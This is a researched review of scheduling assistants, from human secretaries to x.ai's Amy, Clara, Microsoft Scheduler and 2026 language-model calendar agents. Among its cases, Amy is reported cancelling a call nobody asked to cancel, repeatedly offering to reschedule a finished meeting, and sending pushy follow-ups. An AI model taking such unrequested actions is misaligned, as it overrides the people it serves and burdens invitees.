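In *Assistance*, Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) studied administrative assistants and their principals and managers, and described the skills the assistants need. They were surprised that researchers had paid almost no attention to this work, since secretaries are perhaps the standard example of one person assisting another. According to Cranshaw and colleagues, who cite the study, all but one of the assistants said most of their work was related to scheduling.

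*Intelligent Assistants* (Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same study to list what assistants do to keep a principal informed: they skim email, block out events, keep track of what is going on and pull information together. Only blocking out events necessarily leaves a trace in the calendar. The review covers seven studies of human assistants, some of them in operating theaters and classrooms. It also describes assistants who take over from their principal for a short time or a particular task, with partial or full authority.

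Some assistants read everything their boss receives. Muller and Gruen, in *Working Together Inside an Emailbox*, studied executives and assistants who shared an inbox. If Ben's secretary can read his inbox, she may know that his Tuesday client is about to cancel before anyone changes the calendar. She may also decide who gets through to Ben. Dabbish and Baker (2003), in *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, interviewed assistants publicly recognized for their ability about how they decided whether to let somebody interrupt the person they supported. Assistants make a similar decision when someone requests a meeting.

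In the earlier example, this knowledge could lead to a better meeting time. Ana's assistant rules out Tuesday morning because Ben's calendar marks it as busy. Suppose the entry is a weekly catch-up with a colleague who wouldn't mind moving it. Ana gives Tuesday morning a 7 and Chloe gives it an 8. If Ben would give it at least a 6, the total would be at least 21, which beats the 20 points for Wednesday morning, the best slot that the calendars show as free.

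To open up that slot, Ben's secretary has to know that the catch-up can move and that Ana's meeting matters more. She also has to know whether she may move the catch-up without asking Ben. Ana's assistant can't learn any of this from the calendar, and more access would only partly help, because Ben may never have written it down.

The MediaPost columnist who subscribed to Amy had relied on an executive assistant for many years. She expected that Amy would never, for example, look around the door to stop a meeting from running over, or convey her sentiments to people. Conveying sentiments is also part of scheduling. When a secretary turns down all three proposed times, she can make it clear that Ben still wants the meeting. Amy's job was narrower, and MIT Technology Review found that it would not even pass on a reminder to bring a laptop.

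### Offers with a condition attached

Ben's secretary might write that he could probably do Tuesday morning, that she will know by noon whether the catch-up can move, and that she would be grateful if Ana could hold the time. If Ana's assistant treats this as an acceptance, it books a meeting that Ben may not be able to attend. If it treats the message as a refusal, it loses what may be the best slot. It should avoid offering Tuesday morning for Ana's other meetings until noon, then book the time or release it. The drawback of such a hold, which Sen and Durfee analyzed in the 1990s, is that other meetings can't use the hour in the meantime.

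Amy seems to have lacked this option in its early days. In 2015, GeekWire reported that x.ai would probably add tentative appointments, which Amy would put on the calendar at the subscriber's request. Even then, Amy would have needed a further rule for requests from the other side, since Ben's secretary has no authority over Ana's calendar. (In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a later controlled test, each of two assistants can place a hold that the other can see.)

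One subscriber, who had started using x.ai's service a few months earlier, told Business Insider that he'd had "a couple of teething issues" but would have had the same issues with a human assistant, because they would have had to get used to each other. That is a fair point about subscribers, but it applies less well to Ben's secretary, who may deal with Amy only once.

A secretary's involvement can also make it unclear who should attend a meeting. Cranshaw and colleagues reproduce a request in which an organizer asked Cal, the Calendar.help assistant, to work with Kaitlin to find an hour for the organizer and Todd. They don't explain who Kaitlin was, but the wording suggests that she kept Todd's calendar. If so, Cal had to ask Kaitlin when Todd was free, then invite Todd but not Kaitlin.

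A program that counts everyone in the thread as an invitee would wrongly ask when Kaitlin herself was free. It could make another mistake if Kaitlin later offered Friday at two and Todd, having seen the thread on his phone, wrote that Thursday was fine. The program would record two invitees who disagree, although only Todd's calendar is involved. A person would probably ask Kaitlin whether Thursday really was free, since Todd outranks her but she knows his schedule better.

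The paper does not report how this request turned out. Cal had people reading its mail, and uncertainty about who should attend rarely forced them to escalate a request, so they may well have understood this one. Software on its own would have to infer the relationship between Todd and Kaitlin from a few words in an email.

### Changes of plan that nobody had asked for

More detailed accounts come from people who wrote to the assistants about their own meetings. These accounts are still relevant to secretaries, who send the same kinds of messages about delays, follow-ups and refusals.

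In July 2017, a reader who subscribed to Amy described one failure in a comment below a republished version of the column, MediaPost's *The Magic Of AI -- And Amy Ingram*. Someone due to join a call had emailed him and Amy to say that he was running behind and to ask whether they could start 15 minutes later. The reader was happy to wait, but Amy told him that the other man was no longer available, cancelled the call and began looking for a new time. The reader reached the man directly and the call took place, but he suspected that Amy was still trying to reschedule it.

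The man had proposed a small change to a meeting he still intended to join, and the software treated this as a withdrawal. It could have asked the subscriber in one email whether a short delay was acceptable. Years earlier, the redesigned Electric Elves agents could try a short postponement before considering a cancellation.

The reader called this his first mishap with Amy and was otherwise impressed. The columnist replied that she'd had similar incidents and had found it difficult to communicate changes through Amy. By then she arranged a meeting herself if it was important or if there were "nuances" to work out with the other person. She still thought the service was worth $40 a month.

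The Next Web's *I got into a creepy fight with an AI assistant* (2018) describes a longer quarrel. An editor had copied Amy into an email to arrange a half-hour call with the writer. Amy suggested nine o'clock on Friday and listed other free periods on Friday and Monday. These allowed 21 half-hour calls in all, compared with the three possible times that earlier reviewers had received. Amy also invited the writer to propose something else. She sent her availability, and the call went ahead.

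Afterwards, she emailed the editor some more details. Amy replied that it was happy to reschedule the meeting and offered times for the following week. She answered that the meeting had already taken place. A few minutes later, Amy sent the same offer again. She did not realize that Amy was software, and she kept writing back until every other word was in capitals.

Amy first treated an email that asked for nothing as a request for a new time. x.ai's software was supposed to track how far the arrangements had got, and the editor's calendar presumably showed that the agreed time had passed, so the software had the information to recognize that the job was finished. Amy then misread a refusal. The word "reschedule" in the refusal may have misled the software, but this can't be confirmed because the article describes only the emails, not how Amy processed them.

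She mentions that John Richardson had recently written in Wired about a similar run-in with Andrew, x.ai's other assistant. She also worried that Amy might forward her angry emails without any context to the editor, whom she needed to work with. The worry was reasonable, since Mortensen said that same year that subscribers could see the whole exchange. A secretary could have cleared up the misunderstanding without showing the editor the messages in capitals.

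### How hard to press

The writer was already irritated before the call. Amy first emailed her on a Saturday, and when she opened her inbox on Monday morning, she found three follow-ups. She replied somewhat coldly that she had not answered sooner because it was the weekend.

The job candidate who found Cal too pushy had a similar complaint, although Calendar.help relied heavily on human workers. The recruiter assured the candidate that she did not want to annoy somebody they were trying to recruit. Both assistants correctly detected that they had not received an answer but followed up too often, so better language software would not have prevented either complaint.

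Microsoft's later rule against follow-ups outside business hours would have prevented the weekend reminders to The Next Web's writer. But Cal would still have had no way to tell that the recruiter needed this candidate more than the candidate needed her. A secretary who knew that might wait an extra day before writing to the candidate again, or apologize for doing so, but might follow up with a supplier the next morning. In both cases, the organizer's assistant prioritized getting her a quick answer over keeping her on good terms with the invitee.

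Other people had a smoother experience. Computerworld's reporter accepted the first time that Andrew proposed and got an invitation, and ASI Central (2018) concluded from its writer's informal research that most people seemed satisfied with Amy and Andrew. One of Cal's users was delighted when it moved a meeting to two o'clock the same day, which the user hadn't known it could do. These accounts don't disprove the bad ones, and neither set is a representative sample. People who get angry at a scheduling program have a reason to write about it, and booking a reporter's interview with x.ai's chief executive is one of Andrew's easier jobs.

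### Two assistants from one company

Most of these difficulties disappeared when both sides used x.ai, as when Amy and Andrew arranged the call within seconds. The MediaPost columnist who reported that speed was a customer, though the other person on the call was x.ai's founder.

A single program was searching both calendars, so the exchange was less of a negotiation than the two names suggest. Amy did not have to interpret an ambiguous reply from Andrew, and neither assistant had to decide how much to reveal. x.ai hoped to make such meetings common, and according to Business Insider, it ultimately wanted Amy and Andrew to arrange them directly with each other.

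When two programs settle a time in seconds, people also lose a chance to remember a conflicting appointment. Song and colleagues argue that people still need to confirm meeting times because they may not have recorded every appointment or disclosed every preference in their online calendars. People can miss conflicts even when they answer by hand. Before she became a subscriber, the columnist did so when she accepted an appointment that Amy was arranging for someone else. She then discovered that she had double-booked herself and had to ask her contact to come back in an hour.

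### Two assistants from different companies

Suppose instead that Ana uses Amy, Chloe uses Clara, and the two women want to meet without Ben. Each asks her assistant to find a time, so both programs start work as the organizer's assistant. This case is hypothetical, but what could happen next follows from how email assistants worked.

Each assistant sends a list of its subscriber's first three free half-days. Amy offers Monday morning, Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon. Clara offers Monday morning, Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning. If each assistant then accepts the time on the other's list that its subscriber likes best, Amy accepts Monday morning and Clara accepts Tuesday morning. The acceptances cross, so the meeting now has two times. Each assistant may then treat the other's acceptance as a request to reschedule.

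A shared convention would prevent this. If both programs always accepted the earliest possible time, they would both choose Monday morning. But Tuesday morning would be better overall, since Ana and Chloe rate it 7 and 8, compared with 9 and 2 for Monday. The programs could also agree that whichever one wrote first is the organizer. The iTIP standard for calendar invitations already gives one organizer control over an event, but Amy and Clara would have run into trouble before either sent an invitation.

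Without any convention, the exchange could become a loop. The Next Web's writer received the same offer again after turning it down. A person will eventually stop replying, but a second program that answers every scheduling email might not unless its designers have set a limit, much as one of the Electric Elves postponed a single meeting almost 50 times. Human workers could break the loop if they saw enough of the exchange to notice the repetition. Some of Clara's workers might notice, because they could read a meeting's history when they checked a result, but an x.ai trainer asked only to confirm that "Tuesday" was a day probably would not.

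Mortensen expected agents to write to each other in plain English, with a person taking over when one got stuck. This policy lets Amy write to Ben's secretary and to Clara in the same way. But it also means that two programs can misunderstand each other in the same ways a program and a person can, and that someone must be available to handle the difficult cases.

Researchers tried to connect scheduling agents with ordinary language long before x.ai. The 1997 paper *Natural Language Dialogue Service for Appointment Scheduling Agents* describes PASHA II agents, which stored their negotiation strategies as programs that developers could easily modify or replace. An agent's owner could block out times and ask for gaps between appointments. The designers had not yet handled urgent requests that displace scheduled meetings, but they called this a "straight-forward extension".

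Moving the calendar entry is simple once somebody has decided which meeting is more urgent. Ben's secretary decides this from what she knows about Ben and his colleagues. If Amy and Clara could displace each other's meetings by marking a request as high priority, each could mark every request that way, and a shared message format would not help either program determine which claims were true.

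## What became of the email assistants, 2018 to 2023

In 2015, Dennis Mortensen of x.ai expected scheduling agents to write to each other in plain English, but by 2018 his company was offering people ways to arrange a meeting without writing anything. x.ai shut down its assistants in 2021, and Microsoft withdrew its successor to Calendar.help in 2023.

### x.ai moves away from conversation

x.ai began by taking its conversations to another channel. In February 2018 it announced, in *x.ai Launches AI Scheduling Assistants on Slack* (2018), that subscribers could give Amy and Andrew instructions in Slack, a messaging program for workplaces. They still wrote in ordinary English, so the software had just as much to interpret.

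x.ai announced a larger change that October in a press release titled *x.ai Launches Ridiculously Efficient AI Scheduling Software For Busy Professionals Everywhere* (2018). Each subscriber could now have a booking link, which x.ai called a calendar page. They could also reschedule a meeting by moving it on their calendar, reserve a conference room, and book time with coworkers instantly. Mortensen said the company had started with two ideas. The first was that people should deal with the software through conversation. The second was "scheduling nirvana", in which Amy and Andrew would run everyone's calendar and find the best time for all parties at once. He admitted he had been wrong to think conversation was best for every kind of interaction, but he still hoped to achieve the second idea.

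x.ai also cut its prices. According to Serious Insights' *Time to Take on Time as X.AI Repositions and Extends Scheduling Agent*, it had charged individuals $39 a month and teams $59, and had found that organizations gave the service to employees as a reward. It now charged $8 for individuals, $12 per user for teams, and $24 or more for larger companies. On September 9, 2019, x.ai added a free version. Mortensen told Dutta (2019), in *This NY based AI Startup Wants Amy & Andrew to Take Care*, that lower costs per user and network effects made this possible. Meetings between two x.ai users were the easiest to arrange, so each new user made scheduling easier for some of the others. Mortensen's prices now depended partly on a shared system, although he had once wanted agents that could work without one.

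x.ai kept the email assistants but made them check more with the subscriber. In an exchange that Serious Insights reproduces, Amy told the subscriber that it was arranging a 45-minute call, who would phone whom, and that the guest had to attend. If not everyone could make a meeting, the organizer could change someone from required to optional. x.ai also gave subscribers control over follow-ups for each meeting. Its head of growth told Dutta that some users found Amy overzealous with silent guests and others found it timid, and that years of adjustments had brought x.ai "no closer to a happy compromise".

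By its own account, x.ai was growing when it was sold. In a statement included in FirstMark's *Congratulations x.ai! Acquired by Bizzabo* (2021), the company claimed 363 percent more users and 182 percent more meetings in 2020, and said monthly recurring revenue had nearly doubled in 2021. If both 2020 figures compare totals with the year before, meetings per user fell by about 39 percent, as one would expect if many people had tried the free version. The statement does not separate meetings that Amy arranged by email from those that guests booked on a calendar page.

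Bizzabo, which sells software for running conferences and other events, announced its purchase of x.ai on June 3, 2021 (Bizzabo, 2021). It wanted x.ai's software to help people at an event find each other and set a time to meet. The companies did not disclose the price, which Globes' *Bizzabo buys second company within month* (2021) described as "probably relatively small". x.ai had raised about $44 million.

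The founder's closure notice, *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), dates the sale to May 28 and gives October 31 as the last day of service. The founder still called x.ai a "healthy commercial business" and attributed the closure to the two companies' decision to build its scheduling into the event platform of the buyer, Bizzabo, rather than to any failure of the product. x.ai stopped charging immediately, refunded the unused part of annual subscriptions and gave customers tools to export their data.

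### Calendar.help becomes Microsoft Scheduler

Calendar.help moved from Microsoft's research division to the group that develops Outlook, and anyone could sign up for it, according to Practical 365's *Delegate Meeting Coordination to Cortana*. In *Meet your Scheduler*, Valdez (2019) announced a preview of a commercial version, which Microsoft hoped to release in 2020. The pandemic delayed the release by a year, according to Hi-Network's *Microsoft to end its Scheduler meeting-coordination service in September 2023* (2022). Microsoft gives the official start date as June 8, 2021.

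Organizers wrote to Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant, which took over Cal's role. *Scheduler, a new Microsoft 365 service, makes scheduling meetings easier and faster* (Valdez, 2021) describes a procedure that depended on who was invited. For colleagues, Cortana read everyone's free and busy times and found a common slot. It emailed people outside the company a few possible times. If a meeting included both, Cortana first found times that suited the colleagues and then offered these to the outsiders.

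This saves a round of messages, but it extends the organizer's advantage to her whole company. Suppose Ana and Chloe are colleagues and Ben works elsewhere. Ana and Chloe are both free on Monday morning, Tuesday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning. If Cortana offers Ben only the first three times, he will choose Tuesday afternoon and never learn that Wednesday morning, which he likes best, was possible.

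Microsoft still used human workers when the software could not understand a message or the attendees could not agree. Valdez wrote in 2021 that Cortana completed most requests automatically, but gave no figures. The workers could read the email conversation from the point where someone added Cortana, but could not open links or attachments. Practical 365 wrote that this access would worry some customers, because a thread about a meeting can contain confidential information.

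Scheduler cost $10 a month for each organizer, and each customer also needed a licensed mailbox for Cortana. On September 1, 2022, less than 15 months after the launch, Microsoft announced that it would close the service a year later. Microsoft gave no reason in its notice, saying only that it might include some of the features in another product. Outside observers blamed the price and low use. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service* (2022) suggested that too few organizations had been willing to pay extra, and that organizations had trouble identifying the employees who needed it. Petri's *Microsoft to Retire Meeting Scheduler Service in 2023* reports that customers had complained about the price since the launch. Cortana's decline may also have played a part. Microsoft removed Cortana from Windows and most of its mobile apps during 2023, according to Microsoft's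 *End of support for Cortana*, but nobody at Microsoft appears to have publicly linked the two.

### What a meeting cost in paid work

x.ai, Clara Labs and Microsoft did not publish what they spent on labor, but the Calendar.help trial allows an estimate. Averaged over the requests that did not need an expert and those that did, the work took

0.39 × 2.6 + 0.61 × 19.3 ≈ 12.8 minutes,

which costs about $3.20 at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. The real cost was probably higher. Cranshaw and colleagues paid their first freelancers at least about that much, and the staffing company in the field trial paid well above the minimum wage and provided benefits. The workers were also on hourly shifts, so Microsoft paid them while they waited for the next email.

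At $3.20 a request, the subscription prices of the time would have covered very little work:

| Service | Monthly price | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| x.ai, professional edition, 2016 | $39 | 12 |
| x.ai, a subscriber's reported price | $29 | 9 |
| Microsoft Scheduler, 2021 | $10 | 3 |
| x.ai, individual plan, late 2018 | $8 | 2.5 |

The $29 subscriber was a career counsellor in Chennai who set up 25 to 35 calls a week. In Shweta Writes' *Did Amy Ingram just set up that meeting for you?*, he describes how Amy took over this chore. If each call had needed as much work as a Calendar.help request, his calls would have cost x.ai about $350 to $485 a month. With a flat fee, the people who gain most from a service like this also cost it the most. The counsellor was an unusually heavy user, but even the average user in the Calendar.help trial scheduled 2.1 meetings a week, or about nine a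 month, and those would have used up the whole $29.

x.ai may have needed fewer minutes, because its trainers mainly labelled text, while Calendar.help's experts also wrote emails. But at $8 a month, nine requests would leave money for only three and a half minutes of work each, even if x.ai had no other costs. That price made sense only if the software did nearly everything or most subscribers seldom used it.

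The $3.20 price was worthwhile for the organizer only if she saved enough time. The Calendar.help user who estimated that he saved three to five minutes per meeting would have broken even at that price if his time was worth $38 to $64 an hour. Built In's *This NYC startup wants to make sure you never schedule your own* reports Mortensen's estimate of 17 minutes, which would have justified the price for anyone whose time was worth more than about $11 an hour.

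### Why links and shared calendars took the ordinary meetings

A booking link avoids most of this work. When Ben clicks the slot for Tuesday at two, nobody has to interpret what he meant. Once a company has built the booking page, serving a subscriber with 35 calls a week costs it hardly more than serving one with two.

Failures are also easier to see with a booking page. If no slot on Ana's page suits Ben, he knows at once and can write to her. Amy may misread his email and send a normal-looking invitation for the wrong hour, which nobody questions until Ana or Ben is alone on the call. x.ai tried to catch such mistakes earlier by reading the details back to the subscriber, but this gave the subscriber another email to read.

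Shared calendars have the same advantages within a company. Cranshaw and colleagues noticed that people had some difficulty using Calendar.help to arrange meetings with their own teams, because the company already had tools for comparing calendars and its rules for reserving rooms were complicated. Having an assistant email colleagues to ask when they were free was slower than checking their calendars.

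Neither method works well for several people in different organizations. They cannot see each other's calendars, and the first guest to click a link would set the time for everyone. A group poll can collect the answers, but Ana still has to list the times, remind people who have not replied and start again if no time works.

Microsoft had aimed Scheduler at meetings like these. Practical 365 guessed that it would be most useful for groups of four to six, since a larger group is unlikely to have any obvious free slot. But most people do not arrange such meetings often, which makes a monthly fee hard to justify. In the Calendar.help trial, only 15 percent of requests involved three or more people, and some of those people presumably worked for the same company. The reviewer at Office 365 for IT Pros liked Scheduler and thought it worked well, but said he was not its target customer because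 he never arranged very large or complex meetings.

### Competing explanations for the decline

Nobody published figures on how many subscribers left or why. Of the possible explanations, competition from cheaper substitutes has the most direct support, because x.ai itself adopted the booking link and Mortensen explained why. Microsoft also had a free alternative to Scheduler, an Outlook meeting poll called FindTime, which Practical 365 and Petri both mention as a rival. x.ai's reported growth in 2020 is evidence against a simple collapse of its business, but it is consistent with competition from substitutes, since x.ai was by then selling booking links alongside the assistant.

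The case for blaming x.ai's closure on labor costs rests mainly on arithmetic. The early service clearly used a lot of labor, and a former trainer quoted in Big Medium's *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots* sometimes spent 12 hours a day clicking and highlighting phrases. It is less clear that these costs were still a burden when x.ai closed. Dutta counted nearly 20 employees working on accuracy in late 2019, far fewer than the 101 data labellers x.ai had once had, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs. Labor costs therefore explain the early prices and the redesign better than they explain the closure.

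Weak language technology was one reason the labor was necessary. x.ai claimed 98 percent accuracy in October 2018, but a year later Mortensen told Dutta that it was "above 95%" and sometimes not enough. Neither figure came with a definition. If accuracy means the share of emails that Amy read correctly, each meeting takes four emails, and errors are independent, then 92 percent of meetings would be free of mistakes at 98 percent accuracy and 81 percent at 95 percent accuracy. The former trainer whom HireArt interviewed was amazed by how much better ChatGPT was than the Amy of 2016 and 2017. Microsoft announced Scheduler's closure three months before ChatGPT came out, so it is unknown whether better language software would have saved either product. Even with better software, invitees who did not reply would have remained a problem.

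The evidence is weakest for the explanation that invitees' dislike drove the decline. Some invitees complained that the assistants were pushy, but they did not pay for the service, so their irritation could reduce sales only if subscribers heard about it and cared. Some subscribers saw the opposite effect. The counsellor in Chennai liked that clients took Amy for a person, because they felt he was making an effort to arrange the call. Booking links have also annoyed people, but the links are still used. SavvyCal's *x.ai alternative*, a page the booking-link company aimed at x.ai's former customers, quotes a user who praises SavvyCal for removing "the awkwardness of imposing your schedule upon others".

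## Language-model calendar agents, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft closed Scheduler in September 2023. Three months later, Lawless and colleagues published research they had done at Microsoft on MeetMate, a prototype in which a language model did the kind of reading that Calendar.help had left mostly to paid workers. MeetMate could not send email and dealt only with the organizer. The model interpreted what the organizer wrote, and ordinary code determined which times fit. Later designers have also divided the work this way.

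A calendar agent that handles a whole request has more to do. Suppose Ana copies the agent into a thread with Ben and Chloe. The model reads the thread to find out who should attend, for how long and roughly when. It looks up Ana's free times by calling a tool, a function that other software provides. It turns remarks such as "not before ten" into constraints, and code checks possible times against them. The model then writes to Ben and Chloe, interprets their replies and books a time, though some designs require Ana's approval first. Because the model receives all of this as text, it can mistake a sentence in an invitation for an instruction, which raises the question of who may direct the agent.

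### How a remark becomes a test

A settings page can't cover everything people want from a meeting time. In the diary study by Lawless and colleagues, participants stated 211 preferences about suggested times. Just over half were about the day or the time of day. The rest included a five-minute gap between meetings, a large enough room, and a time before the participant had to collect a child.

MeetMate uses a form to collect the attendees, meeting length and time period, because people often leave these out when they write freely. The organizer then types messages in her own words. For each message, the model chooses one of five actions: adding a constraint, deleting one, changing a constraint's priority, replying to the organizer, or requesting a new suggestion.

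Adding a constraint takes two more steps. The model first judges whether MeetMate has the information it needs. For example, MeetMate should turn down a request for a conference room because it has no access to room bookings, but if the organizer wants to meet before she leaves for vacation, it can ask her when she leaves. The model then writes a short Python function that checks whether a possible time meets the constraint.

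A reply such as "any Tuesday after two except the 14th" would become a function that checks the weekday, hour and date, and the program could apply the whole rule to every candidate time. MeetMate took such statements only from the organizer, but the same method could work for an invitee's email.

Each test has a weight, and MeetMate gives a time *t* the score

*w*₁*f*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*t*),

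where *f* is 1 if the time passes the test and 0 if it fails. The weights follow the order of priority, so that passing a more important test always counts for more than passing all the less important ones. The program scores every possible time and picks the best. With 100,000 times and 10,000 constraints, this takes less than ten seconds, so MeetMate doesn't need a specialized solver.

Suppose Ana's priorities, in order, are that she can attend, that Ben can, that Chloe can, and that the meeting is in the morning. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 preserve that order. With the six half-days from the earlier example, Monday morning and Wednesday morning both score 15, and Tuesday afternoon scores 14. When MeetMate offers several times, it starts with the earliest high-scoring one and adds others far from it, because people in the diary study found adjacent times unhelpful. Ana would see Monday morning,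 her favorite, first, but she would also see Wednesday morning, which the ballot email left out. The scores would not show that Ben and Chloe much prefer Wednesday, because the program only has data on when they are free.

A small change in the organizer's wording can move a wish several places in the order. In one example, the same wish ranked first when she wrote that she needed it and fourth when she added "if possible". Lawless and colleagues considered it a weakness that she could not see the list. If she underestimates how much a casual "need" will count, she may never learn why Chloe couldn't come.

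The team tested the generated code against correct versions of the same functions written by software developers. GPT-4's code ran 97 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the meeting times it accepted met the preference, and it accepted 94 percent of the meeting times it should have. The model did worse at judging whether MeetMate had enough information, with an accuracy of about 80 percent. Some of these mistakes would only make MeetMate refuse a request it could have handled. If the model instead writes a test without the necessary information, the organizer gets a suggestion that only appears to respect her wishes.

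These results are for 2023 models, and newer ones presumably write better code. The study is also limited by its choice to serve the organizer. Lawless and colleagues knew that scheduling is a negotiation, but they chose to study the organizer's search for a time, which is the task that Outlook and similar tools support.

### The model proposes and code checks

*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, a November 2026 post by Sze and Zhang on Microsoft's Community Hub, describes an application that schedules training sessions for sports teams that share a facility. In their example, a team needs two daytime sessions of Muay Thai sparring, each two hours long and at least two days apart, in a week when other teams have already booked some of the time.

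The application first converts past schedules and the user's requirements into constraints in a fixed format, such as a number of hours or a minimum gap. A person can review these constraints and add guidance. The model then chooses promising dates, uses tools to look up free slots and proposes a time for each session. Code checks the proposal for session length, total hours, spacing and clashes. A proposal for Monday and Tuesday would fail the spacing check, whatever explanation came with it.

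Sze and Zhang use a model because such checks can't capture some wishes. A user may want Friday kept fairly light, or related activities in the same half of the week. The model can try an interpretation of "fairly light" and change it when the user objects. The user can give further instructions while a run is paused, and a person reviews and approves the schedule.

This arrangement guarantees only that a schedule meets the constraints given to the code. If the model misses Ben's statement that he is away on Tuesday, the code will approve Tuesday. Constraints are also easier to collect for a sports schedule than for a meeting. The sports application gets them at the start, from the user and the records, whereas Ben's arrive by email, possibly after the agent has offered Chloe a time.

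### Clara without the workers

Clara, the email assistant that once relied on workers to label and check its messages, now runs on language models. In *The AI Scheduling Assistant who Runs on Your Schedule and Your Rules*, Clara Labs promises that no human reads the emails in which a subscriber copies Clara, and for that reason recommends the service to lawyers and others with a duty of confidentiality. The company adds that human review was "never part of the design", which may be true of the present software but contradicts Jason Laska's 2018 description of Clara.

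Clara works from the subscriber's calendar, the subscriber's stated preferences and the conversation. The subscriber can protect blocks of time for concentrated work, require gaps between calls and give certain contacts priority. Clara follows up with invitees who don't reply and proposes alternatives without asking the subscriber. It contacts her when a conflict needs her judgment or a request exceeds the limits she has set. Ben can reply with times that suit him, but he has no stored preferences unless he subscribes.

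According to Miller's *Best Practices*, a Clara Labs help page for subscribers, Clara treats everyone copied into an email as a required attendee unless somebody clearly says otherwise. A secretary in the thread could therefore count as required. If the subscriber gives no time frame, Clara offers the subscriber's next available times, so the earliest slots are the most likely to be chosen, as they were with Amy.

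Clara Labs promises that Clara "never substitutes her own judgment for yours", but Miller warns that Clara will use its "best judgment" and go ahead if a subscriber's instructions conflict, such as when she asks for next week but gives a date outside it. Clara may email her if it needs clarification. Miller also advises subscribers against asking why Clara did something, because it is designed to carry out scheduling tasks, not to explain its reasoning. A subscriber can change a meeting set for an odd hour, but she can't ask Clara which of her instructions led to it.

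Miller's *Starter Guide* gives a limit of seven participants per thread. Clara Labs lists a standard plan at $80 a month for 30 meetings, or $2.67 a meeting if the subscriber uses them all. The monthly price is about twice what x.ai charged for its professional edition in 2016, and the price per meeting is a little less than the estimated $3.20 of labor in an average Calendar.help request. If no person reads the mail, much less of that money has to pay for work on each thread, though running the models also costs something. The company claims to have scheduled more than a million meetings in over ten years, which must include many from the period when people helped. It does not publish an error rate for the automated version.

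### Calendly, Google and Microsoft

x.ai had started with an email assistant and added booking links. Calendly has gone in the other direction. On August 19, 2026, Calendly (2026) announced a test version of Callie, an assistant that users can bring into any email thread. Callie reads the thread and answers with a list of times. In Calendly's *Hey, I’m Callie*, the company promises times that "match everyone's needs", but Callie can know an invitee's needs only as far as the invitee has mentioned them or Calendly has some other access to his calendar.

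Callie's setup is also closer to a booking link than that promise suggests. According to Calendly's *How to schedule with Callie over email*, the user needs a Calendly account with settings for one-on-one meetings, and Callie applies the user's default settings to anything left unspecified. In an August version of its instructions, Calendly wrote that Callie worked best for meetings of two. The user must also write from her login address so that Callie recognizes her, and shared mailboxes don't work. This makes it simple to determine who may direct the agent, but it could be awkward for Ben's secretary if she and Ben share a mailbox.

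Google began releasing the Gmail feature "Help me schedule" on October 13, 2025, to customers on several business plans and individual subscribers to its AI plans (Google, 2025). When an email or calendar program already includes such a feature, a company that sells only scheduling has to offer something better. One such company, Clockwise, whose software rearranged colleagues' meetings to give them longer stretches of free time, closed in March 2026.

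Microsoft has put its new scheduling features into Copilot, the assistant in its office programs. Writing for Microsoft in *Copilot in Outlook*, Vargas (2026) says that Copilot draws on the user's emails, meetings, calendar preferences and relationships. This gives it some of the background that a secretary has and that Cal lacked. In April 2026, Shrivastava reported in *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts* that it could answer invitations, resolve clashes, rebook rooms, move one-on-one meetings and suggest which meetings to decline or delegate. The user can watch its progress and intervene.

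According to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI can now fix your meeting conflicts*, a user can ask Copilot to manage a regular check-in and can list acceptable alternatives. If the user then schedules or accepts another meeting at the same hour, Copilot moves the check-in and Outlook notifies the user. Copilot doesn't have to ask each time because the user approved the rule in advance. If Ana uses this for a check-in with Ben, his week changes too, but only Ana has listed the alternatives and approved the rule that gives her other meeting priority.

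In a notice of April 30, Microsoft (2026) extended this approach to calendar rules that users write in ordinary language and must switch on themselves. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* (2026), a reviewer who works with teams from California to Ukraine describes using the agent from its release. His first experiments went badly. He made allowances because it was new and sent Microsoft plenty of feedback, but in July he still found that it struggled to schedule meetings. This is one user's experience, and Microsoft has published no success rate for comparison.

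Microsoft has also introduced Scout, an agent that runs in the background. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026) reports that Scout schedules meetings across time zones and reserves time for upcoming work. Each Scout agent has its own identity in the organization's directory, so administrators can trace its actions. The organization decides what the agent can access, and sensitive actions can require a person's approval. Scout acts for the employee within limits her employer sets, so both have authority over it. Individual x.ai subscribers did not share authority over their scheduling agent with an employer.

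### Learning which meeting a person would choose

Copilot's user has to tell it which meetings can move. An agent could instead learn this from her past choices, as PTIME and Tom Mitchell's calendar program tried to do. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this. They generated calendars for ten fictional people in two organizations modeled on workplaces such as a research laboratory and a technology company. Each person had hidden priorities, such as keeping to deadlines or looking after staff, which the researchers based on interviews and real calendars.

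In each round, an agent saw several overlapping events and had to accept exactly one. It could see the organization chart, the event details and a number of earlier rounds, and after each decision it learned what the person would have chosen. The 104 rounds covered a simulated year. In the main test, every clash involved five events, so random guessing would have been wrong 80 percent of the time.

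| Model or method | Average error over 104 rounds | Change in error from first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 9% lower |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | 16% lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% lower |
| Prompting with an added memory | 40% | 16% higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 3% higher |

The better models could clearly judge, to some extent, which meetings matter, but they learned little about the particular person. Li and colleagues found that showing a model more of the earlier rounds did not reliably help. The models also seem to have difficulty with individual decisions, since even in a single round, one of the models made more mistakes as the number of clashing events rose.

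PEARL, the method the paper proposes, gives the agent a small notebook of strategies in plain language, such as a note that this person puts deadlines ahead of routine meetings. The agent can consult and revise the notebook before each decision. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, at first rewarding it mainly for working out the person's priorities and later for making choices that fit them. PEARL's error rate fell by 76 percent between the first and last quarters of the year, and its average error was 55 percent lower than that of the strongest alternative.

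PEARL was trained on data from the same generator that produced the tests, so the simulated people in both had similar kinds of priorities. Real people are less consistent, and they rarely tell an assistant after every clash which meeting they wanted. The models in the comparison also date from 2025 or earlier.

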